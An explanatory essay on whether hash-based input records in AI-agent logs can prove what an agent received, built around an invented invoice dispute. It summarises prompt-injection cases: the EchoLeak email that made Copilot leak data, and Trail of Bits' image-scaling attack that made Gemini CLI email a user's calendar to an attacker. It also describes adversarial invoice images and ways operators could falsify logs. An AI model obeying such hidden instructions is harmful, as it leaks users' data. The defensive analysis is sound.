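# Can content fingerprints prove what an AI system saw? Cryptographic and perceptual hashes under attack

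## What an input record is supposed to prove

A content fingerprint is a short value computed from a file, image, recording or web page, which lets someone recognise the same content later without keeping a copy. A hash function computes the fingerprint, which is also called a digest. In several recent proposals for logging the activity of AI systems, the log keeps a digest of each input, while the input itself is stored elsewhere or not kept. An input record is a log entry meant to show what an AI system received. Almost any such record is good enough when everyone involved is honest, but it is much less clear what one can prove when someone has a motive to deceive.

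Most of these systems are AI agents, programs built around a language model that use tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a bank account to carry out multi-step tasks. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) report in *AI Identity* that agents now run real transactions across company boundaries, mostly without continuous human supervision. Much of their input is not typed text. Microsoft's Payables Agent, according to *FAQ for Payables Agent*, watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, extracts the vendor, dates and amounts, and drafts a purchase invoice for a person to approve. Other systems also handle payments. Ramp, an expense-management company, sells agents for invoice coding, approval and payment processing, according to Bramwell (2025) in *Ramp Launches Accounts Payable Agents*. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a system in which one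 agent reads invoices sent as PDFs or images and another executes payments. *PerceptFence* (2026) deals with assistants that take in a user's shared screen and speech.

### Accidents, disputes and audits

After an accident, investigators want to see the content that triggered it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. Public advisories described what happened but omitted the details needed to pinpoint why the assistant complied. A proper diagnosis would require the email, the intermediate prompts and the outputs. More generally, reconstructing an incident requires the model's complete inputs.

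Disputes about money create the same need among people who may not trust each other. Aashis Luitel, in Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), imagines a shopper who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the shopper's account, the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has the charge. All three records may be accurate, but nothing in them links the charge to the task. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that banks, likewise, may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Where statutes don't settle a dispute between user and provider, the answer depends on the facts of the case, which include "what records exist", according to the law firm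 Goodwin's note *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). When the agent acts on something it read, the contents of the page are another fact to establish.

An auditor may ask the same thing even without an accident or dispute, and there will be more logs to ask about once the EU's logging duties for high-risk AI systems begin to apply in December 2027. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim about an agent can be checked only if it names the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. The claim "We log everything the agent sees" does not meet this standard because it leaves out some of these details, such as the period covered.

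### Why logs keep fingerprints instead of content

One reason to record a digest of what an agent saw, rather than a full copy, is to save storage. A digest from SHA-256, a widely used hash function, takes 32 bytes whatever the size of the input. Microsoft limits its invoice agent to 100 emails a day, with up to ten attachments per email and 5 MB per attachment, so the agent could receive at most 5 GB of attachments a day. The digests of those 1,000 attachments would take up 32 kilobytes.

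Privacy matters more in the proposals themselves. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a draft logging format submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, forbids raw input in audit records and prescribes a SHA-256 digest instead. An operator who wants the raw data for debugging must keep it in a separate system with its own access controls. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the record similarly holds a hash of each segment of content the agent observes and of each screenshot, and points to another store for the full material. The log in *PerceptFence* leaves out raw screen text and raw speech.

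*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a practical benefit of this division. Its system can make old content unrecoverable while keeping the digests in the log, so a company can honour an erasure request without breaking its audit history. However, Sharif's draft acknowledges that a record may contain personal data even in hashed form, and it requires operators to be able to find and erase such records too.

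Investigators, by contrast, have reason to want the full inputs kept. Ezell and colleagues want developers to store complete inputs and outputs by default for an initial period, and for longer when an investigation calls for it, though they accept that storage costs and privacy set limits. Retention periods can be short. Microsoft keeps its agent's prompts and responses for 20 days, and a dispute over an invoice can easily start after that. The PDF may survive in someone's mailbox, but by then that person is probably a party to the dispute. The operator may have only the digest left, which is useful only if someone produces a file to compare with it.

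### Hashes, digests and matches

Fingerprints come from two families of function, cryptographic and perceptual hashes, which do nearly opposite jobs. A cryptographic hash, such as SHA-256, identifies exact bytes. It turns an input of any length into an output of fixed length, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls a digest. Changing any bit of the input changes the digest completely.

When a file *x* arrives, the log stores its hash, *H*(*x*). Anyone who later has a file *y* can compute *H*(*y*) and compare the two values. A mismatch proves that *y* is not *x*, while a match means that *y* is almost certainly *x*, provided *H* has the properties listed in NIST's glossary entry for *hash function*.

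There are more possible files than possible digests, so some different files must share a digest. Two such files are called a collision, and a sound cryptographic hash makes finding one computationally infeasible. A second preimage is a different file with the same digest as one particular file fixed in advance. It is harder to find than a collision, because someone looking for a collision can choose both files. NIST also lists preimage resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find any input that produces a given randomly chosen digest. A digest therefore hides a file unless someone can guess its contents. A person who knew everything in an invoice file except the amount could try plausible amounts until one produced the logged digest.

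A perceptual hash tolerates small changes. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, describe such functions as mapping inputs that people perceive as similar to close outputs. "Close" needs a number, and the matching threshold supplies it. If *P* is the function, *d* a measure of distance between digests and *t* the threshold, two images match when

*d*(*P*(*x*), *P*(*y*)) ≤ *t*.

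A near-collision occurs when two different images have digests that fall within the threshold, even if the digests are not equal. This is enough to pass one image off as the other. Some collisions, called natural collisions, occur between images that nobody altered to produce them.

The comparison can produce a false match, which treats different content as the same, or a missed match, which treats content that looks the same as if it were different. Evasion means causing a missed match on purpose, by changing an image slightly so that its perceptual hash no longer matches. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), which calls perceptual hashes "soft" hashes, notes that a lookup may return several matches or a mistaken one, and says human verification is important when the stakes are high. With a cryptographic hash, missed matches are normal. Saving a photograph again at a different quality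 changes the digest, even if no viewer could tell the two versions apart.

### An invoice for $1,200 or $7,200

In an invented case, a supplier emails a company an invoice as an image. The company's AI agent opens the file, its software decodes and resizes the picture, and a model reads the amount. The agent pays $7,200. An input record in its log holds the time, the sender and a digest of the file. Two months later the company, which operates the agent and keeps the log, says the invoice was for $1,200 and asks for $6,000 back. The supplier says it was for $7,200. The company's stored copy of the file has expired. Each side produces an image, and the two differ in a single digit.

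Several different histories fit these facts. The supplier may have billed $7,200, and somebody at the company later altered a copy. The supplier may have billed $1,200, and the model misread the 1 as a 7. A stranger may have broken into the supplier's correspondence and changed the invoice before it arrived. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) cites accountants' guidance on a roughly similar fraud, in which compromised vendor correspondence carries altered payment instructions. It adds that image generators could supply realistic invoices for this fraud, although the published advisories tie no documented case to a named image model. Or the supplier may have sent an image that a person reads as $1,200 and the software reads as $7,200. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) showed that an invoice image can look normal and still make a document-reading model give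 a wrong answer.

Whether the digest helps anyone choose between these histories depends on which claim it supports.

### Three claims a record might support

The exact-file claim is that this file, byte for byte, is the one that arrived. A cryptographic digest suits this claim. If the supplier's $7,200 image has the logged digest and the operator's $1,200 image does not, then the supplier has produced the file that the agent's software logged, provided that nobody has found a colliding file or changed the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) similarly describes a stored hash as proof of existence and integrity. If the supplier exported the invoice afresh from its accounting software, or a mail program compressed the attachment, neither image will match and the digest can't support either side. A match also doesn't show that the document's contents are true. As Pintore and colleagues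 point out, integrity checks protect a document against alteration after upload, so they don't detect a forgery made at the source.

The weaker, look-alike claim is that something resembling this image arrived. Perceptual digests are attractive because they can support this claim even when somebody has compressed or resized the copy. But the two invoices in the dispute also look alike. They have the same letterhead, layout and text except for one digit, which makes a difference of $6,000. Depending on the function and the threshold, both images might match the record. A perceptual match could then help to show that an invoice from this supplier arrived, which neither side denies, but not which amount was on it.

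The model-input claim is that these are the data that reached the model. Between the mailbox and the model, software decodes the file, resizes it and prepares it in other ways, so a digest of the emailed file does not by itself establish what the model received. The operator could log a digest of the prepared data, but the supplier never held those data and could check the digest only by repeating the preparation exactly. The claim matters most between the operator and whoever sold it the agent, because if the prepared image plainly read $1,200, the fault lies with the model, not the resizing software. Even then, the record would show only what the model received. Ezell and colleagues treat a failure to detect an input, or to understand what it means for the task, as a separate kind of cause, which investigators look for in the agent's outputs and reasoning.

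### Who might deceive, and what they would gain

According to Zhao, whether a record deserves trust depends on who wrote it and who could change it. With a fingerprint, it also matters who made the content, because that person acts before any record exists. *Media Integrity and Authentication* makes a similar distinction for databases of known media, where someone may manipulate an item before or after its hash enters the database.

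The supplier controls the bytes that arrive. Suppose the agreed price was $1,200 and the supplier sent an image that people would read as $1,200 and the model as $7,200. A false match would let the supplier keep the overpayment, because a second image with the same digest, plainly marked $7,200, would make the payment look correct. The supplier makes both images, so a collision would be enough. A missed match would help a supplier who bills twice for the same work. The enterprise system described above includes an agent that looks for duplicate invoices, and if such a check relied on perceptual digests, evasion would get the second bill through.

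The operator keeps the log and usually runs the software that computes the digests. It gains from a false match if a doctored $1,200 image fits the record, because that image supports the demand for a refund. It gains from a missed match if the supplier's genuine $7,200 image doesn't fit, because it can then deny having received it. But an operator with full control of the log can replace the digest or never write the entry, so it doesn't need to attack the hash function. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* acknowledges that one must still trust the operator when an append-only log sits inside the operator's domain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) is designed to let outsiders verify a log without trusting the operator, but it guarantees only the integrity of the events it records, not that every event reaches it. The strength of the hash starts to constrain the operator once someone else holds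 a copy of the digest.

A party to the later dispute may have had no part in the payment. Say the company has insurance against its agent's mistakes and claims $6,000 because the model read a $1,200 invoice as $7,200. The insurer owes nothing if the agent paid what was on the page, so it would profit from a false match between the logged digest and a $7,200 image. The insurer gets involved only after the input is logged and cannot choose that input, so it would need a second preimage to defeat a cryptographic hash. To defeat a perceptual hash, it would need only a $7,200 image that falls within the threshold. The insurer would benefit just as much if the real invoice failed to match, and this might happen without any effort on its part. If the only surviving copy was compressed by a mail program, its SHA-256 digest will not match the log, and the insurer can say that the company has failed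 to prove its claim.

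## Cryptographic hashes and tamper-evident agent logs

In the invoice dispute, a matching digest shows which file arrived only if nobody could make a second file with the same digest and nobody has changed the log since. SHA-256 makes it infeasible in practice to produce such a file. The log is harder to secure, because a hash can't show who wrote an entry or whether it was true at the time.

### The work a forger faces

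A hash function with *n*-bit digests and no weaknesses gives each new input an effectively random value out of 2^*n* possible ones. Someone who has only a digest can do no better than try inputs one after another until one produces it (a preimage). Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^*n*, so the search takes about 2^*n* attempts on average. Finding a different file with the same digest as a known one (a second preimage) also takes about 2^*n* attempts, since having the original file doesn't help. A forger who only needs to match any one of a million logged files needs about a million times fewer attempts. For SHA-256, this reduces the number from 2^256 to about 2^236, which makes no practical difference.

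Collisions are much cheaper. The forger doesn't have to hit a given digest and can compare each attempt with all the earlier ones. After *q* attempts there are *q*(*q* − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair agrees with probability 1/2^*n*. The chance of at least one collision is therefore roughly

1 − exp(−*q*² / 2^(*n*+1)).

This reaches one half when *q* is about 1.18 × 2^(*n*/2). Cryptographers call it the birthday bound because the same arithmetic explains why a group of 23 people has an even chance of containing two with the same birthday.

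For SHA-256, the formula gives about 4 × 10^38 attempts. The Bitcoin network, which runs on SHA-256, made around 10^21 attempts a second in late 2025. At that rate, reaching an even chance of one collision would take about 13 billion years. If a company logged 1,000 attachments a day for ten years, the chance that any two different files shared a digest by accident would be about 6 × 10^−65.

These margins depend on keeping the whole digest. If a developer stored only the first 64 bits to save space, a forger could expect to find a collision after about 5 billion attempts, which would take a good graphics card less than a minute.

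### MD5, SHA-1 and the state of SHA-256

The birthday bound assumes that the hash function has no weaknesses, but two of SHA-256's predecessors had them. MD5, published in 1992, has 128-bit digests, so a collision should take about 2^64 attempts. In 2004 Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues presented collisions found with far less work, and an ordinary laptop can now produce one in seconds. SHA-1 has 160-bit digests and a birthday bound of about 2^80. In 2017 researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest, which they found after about 2^63 computations. Three years later Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin produced a SHA-1 collision between two messages whose beginnings they could choose freely, for less than $100,000 in rented graphics cards.

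Neither function has lost its second-preimage resistance in practice. If the invoice log used MD5, the supplier could cheat with a collision, but the insurer, who needs a second preimage, still could not.

SHA-256 mixes each block of input in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the first practical collisions for 35 steps. It also describes theoretical attacks on 36 and 37 steps, but at 38 steps the probabilities became too low for an effective attack. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* set the previous practical record with a computation that took 1.2 hours on 64 processor threads. The record before that, from 2013, was 28 steps. Practical attacks have therefore advanced by seven steps in 13 years and remain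 29 steps short of the full function, for which nobody has published a collision.

In early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The details are not yet public. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. RSA and elliptic curves are methods for encryption and signatures, and SHA-256 uses neither.

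OpenAI and Anthropic also said that the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. This is mildly reassuring, because one of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, can run on SHA-256. But its designers avoided relying on collision resistance, so the statement is weaker evidence about collisions. The cryptographer Aumasson's opinion in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (2026) is older but more directly relevant, because hash functions are part of symmetric cryptography. Aumasson was commenting in July on a search by Anthropic's model Claude Mythos, which improved an attack on a 7-round version of the AES cipher but found no attack on the full 10 rounds. That result is about AES, and models have improved since July, but for now SHA-256 remains the least worrying part of an agent log.

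### A chain of three entries

A hash chain uses the same function to protect the log itself. Each entry includes the digest of the whole entry before it. For the invoice, a minimal chain might look like this, where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the digests of entries 1 and 2.

| Entry | What the software writes | Digest of the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:00, invoice received from the supplier, SHA-256 digest of the file | none |
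| 2 | 09:01, model reads the amount as $7,200 | *h*₁ |
| 3 | 09:02, agent pays $7,200 | *h*₂ |

Suppose the company later wants the log to support its $1,200 image, and replaces the file digest in entry 1. Entry 1's digest no longer matches the *h*₁ in entry 2, and anyone who recomputes it will notice. If the company corrects entry 2, that entry's digest no longer matches the *h*₂ in entry 3. Deleting entry 2 doesn't work, because entry 3 still contains *h*₂ and no remaining entry has that digest. The same check detects reordered entries.

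Entry 3 has no such protection, since nothing comes after it. The company could change or drop it, and the remaining chain would still pass. To prevent this, someone else needs a copy of *h*₃, the digest of the last entry.

If there is no outside copy, the company can also rewrite the whole chain. It changes entry 1, recomputes *h*₁, puts the new value in entry 2 and continues to the end, which produces a valid chain. Sharif gives timings of about 0.11 milliseconds to put an entry into standard form and hash it. At that rate, rewriting a year's log for an agent that writes 10,000 entries a day would take less than seven minutes. If every entry is signed and the company has the signing key, the rewrite takes about two hours.

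Omissions are even harder to detect. Suppose the supplier sent a corrected invoice at 09:01 and the software never logged it. Entry 2 would still refer correctly to entry 1, so the chain would show no gap. A chain also can't expose an entry that was false when it was written. If the software logs the digest of a doctored image when the invoice arrives, every later check will correctly confirm that the digest hasn't changed.

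### What two drafts for agent logs record

Two internet drafts from 2026 turn this construction into formats for agent logs. Sharif's Agent Audit Trail chains each record to the complete record before it and bars raw inputs from the log, but the digest meant to replace the input is an optional field. A record of a tool's response must include a digest of that response, so if the agent fetches the invoice through a mail tool, the log will contain a digest computed from everything the tool returned. That may include other data that the supplier doesn't have. If the invoice reaches the agent in some other way, a log can follow the format without containing any digest of it.

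The draft also has an optional field called a content fingerprint, which holds a single SHA-256 digest of the full content of an action, including any input, output and reasoning. The field is meant to prove that the content once existed, even after someone has erased it. A supplier who has only the invoice couldn't check the digest, because recomputing it also requires the agent's output and reasoning.

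For high-risk systems, the August revision requires a record before any action that moves money. This improves on a log that the operator could write after the payment, but whoever writes the record also declares whether it came before or after. The erasure rules let an operator replace a record, for instance to satisfy a privacy request, with a "tombstone" that keeps the original record's digest so that checking software can accept the break in the chain. An operator could use this to remove the entry about the invoice. Anyone reading the log would see that a record had been erased and the stated reason, but would have to take that reason on trust.

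An archive in the Agentic Integrity Verification Standard (*AIVS*; Stone, 2026) contains the agent's inputs and outputs, with passwords and similar secrets redacted. But the digest of each row covers only seven fields: the row number, session, action type, tool name, cost, time and previous digest. Stone left out the inputs and outputs so that software can redact or shorten them without breaking the chain.

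This is a serious gap in a dispute about what an agent read. The company could change the logged amount from $7,200 to $1,200, or swap one file digest for another, and every row would still pass and the checking script would report that the session proof is "intact and unmodified". A signature wouldn't help, because it covers only a digest computed from the row digests. The script also comes in the same archive as the log, so a dishonest company could supply one that always reports success. Stone offers a separate copy of the checking software, which is the one to use in a dispute.

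AIVS-Micro, a smaller format in the same draft, does tie a signature to content. It signs a web page's address, the time, and a SHA-256 digest of the page's DOM, the structured version of the page that a browser builds.

Stone's list of changes also records a collision problem unrelated to SHA-256. Until April 2026, the software joined a row's fields with colons before hashing them. The fields "a:b" and "c" gave the same string as "a" and "b:c", so two different rows could have the same digest. Stone fixed this by switching to a standard form of JSON, a text format for structured data.

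Neither draft has special rules for images or audio, and neither mentions perceptual hashes. An image counts as a string of bytes, like any other input.

Both drafts have little official standing. They are individual submissions to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which anyone can make, so a vendor that advertises compliance with either one is, for now, following one author's proposal. Such drafts lapse after six months unless the author renews them, and the current versions expire in February and March 2027. Each carries a notice that it should be cited only as work in progress. Sharif hopes to put Agent Audit Trail on the standards track, but the Task Force's tracker listed the March version with no publication stream. Stone aims only for an informational document.

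### What EU law asks of logs

Sharif and Stone both present their formats as ways to comply with the EU AI Act, which requires less than either draft provides in some respects and more in others. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. These events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, or to monitoring by the organisation that uses the system. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 26 places a similar duty on organisations that use the systems.

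Neither Article 12 nor Article 19 mentions hash chains, signatures or digests. The adopted text of Article 12 also doesn't require logs to conform to recognised standards, although Sharif cites it as doing so. Article 12 specifies which inputs must be logged only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out a face in a crowd. Those systems' logs must include, among other things, the input data for which a search led to a match.

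Sharif's compliance checklist uses the optional input digest to meet this rule, which looks doubtful because the Article requires the input data. An investigator needs to see the photograph itself to tell whether the system confused two faces.

The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, the date Sharif still gives, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring and border control, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. An agent that pays a company's invoices probably isn't high-risk under the Act, so the company in the invoice dispute may have had no duty under Articles 12 and 19 to keep a log.

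### Who vouches for an entry

If the company writes the log, keeps it and holds the signing key, outsiders have only the company's word that the log is accurate. Stone accepts that an agent that controls its own logging can build a false but consistent chain from the start, and recommends using a separate process or an outside logging service. Sharif lets agents at the two lowest trust levels write their own records, but recommends that at higher levels an independent component, such as a gateway between the agent and its tools, write them. Sharif reasons that this component has no incentive to omit or alter anything.

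That may be true where the danger is a misbehaving agent. But in the invoice dispute, the company has the incentive to misbehave, and companies usually run their own gateways. An appendix to Sharif's draft suggests that someone other than the agent's operator, perhaps an outside auditor, should run the append-only copy of the log, which is closer to what the supplier would want.

An outside witness can help detect tampering without seeing any content. When the day ends, the company sends *h*₃ to a timestamping service, which returns a signed statement that it received this digest at this time. A full rewrite two months later would then be detectable, because the new last digest wouldn't match the statement. Sharif puts the delay at 50 to 200 milliseconds per request and recommends sending entries in batches. But the timestamp doesn't show whether the entries are true or complete. A company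 that planned ahead could have two chains timestamped on the same day, one for each amount, and later produce whichever it needed. This fails if the supplier also gets a copy of *h*₃ that day.

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the services an agent calls record its requests. The receiving service carries out each request and writes a receipt containing SHA-256 digests of the input it received and the output it returned. It encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public append-only log. The owner can later search the log for receipts that belong to the agent's authorisation token. Even someone with complete control of the agent and its servers can't forge these receipts, because the receiving services hold the signing keys. Each receipt is 467 bytes and takes about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28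 milliseconds to check.

For the invoice, the useful receipt would come from whoever delivered the file. A mail provider with no stake in the outcome would be a very good source for it. The bank never saw the invoice, so its receipt would prove only that the agent asked to pay $7,200, which nobody disputes. If the agent had downloaded the invoice from the supplier's billing site, the signature would come from a party to the dispute.

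Figuera acknowledges that an agent leaves no receipts if it avoids the services that take part, and that a service can collude with the operator. The person running the log could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass every check. Services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

With trusted hardware, users rely on a chip and its manufacturer, or a cloud company, instead of the human witness. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for users to confirm that an agent's developer runs the safety filter, or guardrail, that the developer advertises. The guardrail and the agent run in an enclave, an isolated area of a server that its owner can't secretly modify. When the guardrail program loads, the platform takes a hash of its code. For each request, the program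 computes a digest of the input and the response together, and the platform signs both the code hash and the digest. A user who has the published code, the input and the response can recompute both values and compare them with the signed ones.

Jin and colleagues tested this with agents on Amazon's cloud. They altered the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the response in 210 trials, and verification rejected the altered version every time. Running inside the enclave made the guardrail and the agent's responses 25% to 38% slower, and producing the signed statement added about a tenth of a second. The server cost $0.192 an hour, against $0.0104 for an ordinary one that could run the same agent.

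Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the method as proof of safety, because a valid proof may mean little. Users have to trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect its keys. The guardrail can be wrong, and one that the researchers tested caught only 54% of unsafe content. Since its code is public, a malicious developer can look for ways around it. A bug in the measured program could also let the agent, which the hardware doesn't measure, bypass the guardrail.

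The method is also limited as an input record because its proof covers only what reaches the enclave. In the paper's setting, the user wrote the input and can compare it with the proof. In the invoice case, the company passes the file to the enclave and could substitute a doctored $1,200 image that no supplier sent. The hardware would then sign an accurate statement about the doctored image. The supplier could show that the statement didn't cover its own file, but the two sides would still disagree about which file arrived. The language model also ran outside the enclave, on another company's servers, so the proof covers the program that called the model but not the model's processing.

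Most of these arrangements need signatures, and December's news matters more for signatures than for SHA-256. Sharif, Stone and Figuera all specify elliptic-curve signatures. If Prince's advice is right, someone who can exploit the weakness could sign a receipt in a bank's name. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that officials see no immediate threat but researchers expect the attacks to improve. Figuera's design is also exposed because it keeps receipts in a public log under elliptic-curve encryption. The US National Security Agency warns, in the advisory Tsai quotes, that adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. A digest the supplier has held since the day of the payment doesn't depend on any signature, although the supplier would need another way to prove where the digest came from.

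### The price of exactness

Even with a sound hash function and an honest witness, harmless changes such as recompressing an image break the match. An image file usually also contains metadata, such as a date or the name of the software that saved it, and changing the date changes the digest without altering a pixel. Many programs write the creation time into a PDF, so two exports of the same invoice can have different digests.

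The number of bits that differ between two SHA-256 digests does not show how much the inputs differ. Any two different inputs produce digests that differ in about 128 of their 256 bits on average, whether someone changed the date in an invoice's metadata or replaced the invoice with an unrelated photograph.

Two programs may write the same JSON log entry with its fields in a different order, which changes the entry's cryptographic hash. Sharif and Stone both prescribe a standard form that turns the same entry into the same bytes. Images have no equivalent, because once a mail program has recompressed an image, some of the original data is lost and no standard form can restore it.

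Web pages are worse because they often change between visits. A page may include an advertisement, a clock or a code that identifies the visitor's session. An auditor who returns to the address in an AIVS-Micro record a minute later may well get a different digest, even if the price and terms are the same.

Large image datasets often consist of a list of web addresses, and an attacker who buys an expired domain can put a different picture at an address on the list. Publishing a digest with each address would let people reject the substitute. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared the original files in Conceptual Captions, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned images, with what the same addresses later returned. About 2.9 million images were still available, but only 1.1 million matched their original digests. Requiring exact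 matches would have discarded the other 1.8 million, more than 60% of the available images. A perceptual hash would have kept many of them, but Carlini and colleagues doubted that it would stop an attacker, who could alter a harmful picture until its hash matched.

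## The difference between the logged file and what reached the model

A matching digest and an honest witness can show which invoice file arrived, but the model received an array of numbers that other software made from that file, often after discarding part of the image.

### From a file to an array of numbers

Say the invoice is a scanned A4 page, a JPEG of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels, and the company's agent sends it to one of Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, the agent can put the file's bytes in the request, refer to a file it uploaded earlier, or give a web address. If it gives an address, Anthropic fetches the image, and the company may never have the bytes that the model's software used. The company could download and hash its own copy, but the site might have sent Anthropic a different file.

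The software then decodes the file. A JPEG stores each small block of the picture as a mixture of wave patterns, which the decoder adds together to recover the pixels. It also usually stores brightness separately from colour, so the software converts the result to red, green and blue. Each pixel is now three whole numbers between 0 and 255. Claude doesn't receive the file's metadata, and if the file is an animation, it receives only the first frame.

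Then the software may shrink the picture. Claude processes images in patches of 28 by 28 pixels, and Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the exact rule. For models on the standard tier, neither side may exceed 1,568 pixels, and an image of width *w* and height *h* must also satisfy

⌈*w*/28⌉ × ⌈*h*/28⌉ ≤ 1,568,

where the brackets mean rounding up. The invoice passes the first test but needs 39 × 55 = 2,145 patches. The software therefore shrinks it to 924 by 1,307 pixels, which removes about a quarter of the pixels, and adds a blank strip at the bottom to make the height a multiple of 28. The result divides into 33 × 47 = 1,551 patches.

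Finally, the software converts the pixel values to the scale used in the model's training. The model receives these converted values as its input. Hugging Face's *Image Processor* calls this step normalisation. On a scale from −1 to 1, for example, a brightness of 200 becomes 200/127.5 − 1, or about 0.569.

Other models prepare images differently. *How Far Are We From On-Device VLM Inference?* (2026) distinguishes models that resize every image to one fixed size, models that accept varying sizes, and models that cut images into tiles. Developers typically prepare images the same way they did in training, because changing the method can make the model less accurate.

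### One invoice at several sizes

The size at which the invoice reaches a model depends on the model and its settings. The sizes below follow from Anthropic's and OpenAI's published rules and exclude any blank padding. A digit in 10-point type is about 13 pixels tall in a scan like this one.

| Model and setting | Size after preparation (pixels) | Height of the digit (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,075 × 1,520 | 13 |
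| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 924 × 1,307 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra, default | 1,075 × 1,520 | 13 |
| GPT-6 Astra, "low" detail | 362 × 512 | 4 |
| GPT-5.1, default | 768 × 1,085 | 9 |

Claude Opus 5.5 is on Anthropic's high-resolution tier, which allows up to 2,576 pixels a side and 4,784 patches. By default, GPT-6 Astra keeps an image's dimensions unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels, and the API rejects images that need more than 30,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels. The "low" setting fits every image into a 512-by-512-pixel square. For GPT-5.1, the software fits the image into a 2,048-by-2,048-pixel square and then reduces the shorter side to 768 pixels.

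A 1 and a 7 are hard to tell apart when they are four pixels tall. A company that chose the "low" setting to save money could pay $7,200 on a $1,200 invoice even if nobody attacked it. Its log would hold a correct digest of a file in which the amount is legible, and an investigator who opened that file would probably blame the model for misreading it.

When a customer sends a PDF, Anthropic's servers turn each page into a picture, and the customer doesn't control its dimensions. Google's Gemini 3 models use 560 tokens (the units in which models process data) for a PDF page by default, half as many as for an image. If a developer sets the resolution explicitly, the model also gets the text stored in the PDF, which a hash of the page's picture alone wouldn't cover.

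### Images that look different after shrinking

An attacker can exploit this gap. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes images that look harmless at full size but show hidden instructions once an AI system shrinks them. In one demonstration, a user gave such an image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line tool, which was set to run actions through the automation service Zapier without asking for confirmation. The model followed the hidden instructions and emailed the user's calendar data to the attacker.

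Trail of Bits also succeeded against Gemini's web interface and API, Vertex AI Studio (Google's tool for developers), Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI product. The firm concluded that many other systems were vulnerable.

The command-line tool showed no preview, so its user couldn't see the smaller image. Vertex AI Studio was arguably worse, because it displayed the full-size image while the model received the shrunken one, so a careful user who checked the screen would have been falsely reassured.

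An input record could mislead an investigator in the same way. The digest of the uploaded file would be correct, and the file that matched it would look harmless. The investigator could make the instructions visible again by shrinking the original as the system had, but only if they thought to do this and knew which method the system had used.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the dimensions of uploads instead of shrinking images. If a system must transform an image, Trail of Bits says it should show the user a preview of what the model will receive, even in command-line tools and APIs. A preview is little help when an invoice agent runs unattended, but software that can produce a preview can also log it. Trail of Bits considers it a stronger defence to design systems so that text in an image can't trigger a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation.

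Current products follow some of this advice. GPT-6 Astra's default leaves ordinary images at full size. Anthropic still shrinks oversized images by default, but a developer can mark an image so that the API rejects it instead. Because a high-resolution image can use about three times as many tokens as the same image on the standard tier, Anthropic suggests that developers who don't need the detail shrink images before sending them. Shrinking an image first doesn't remove the danger Trail of Bits found, but the developer then has the smaller image and can log its digest.

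### Frames, channels and transcripts

With video, the model may receive only a small fraction of the file. By default, Gemini models get one frame per second, according to Google's *Video understanding*. A ten-minute recording at 30 frames per second contains 18,000 frames, and the model gets 600 of them. Google warns that fast action may lose detail. Developers can also change the sampling rate or select only part of the video, but none of this changes the file's digest.

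Several recent Gemini models also have an "agentic" mode, in which the model chooses which frames, sound or transcripts to load, and which can use up to 88% fewer tokens on long videos. The response includes an entry for each load, but in Google's sample response these entries contain only an identifier and a signature, with no times. An auditor with that response and the original video could tell that the model had looked at parts of the video, but not which parts.

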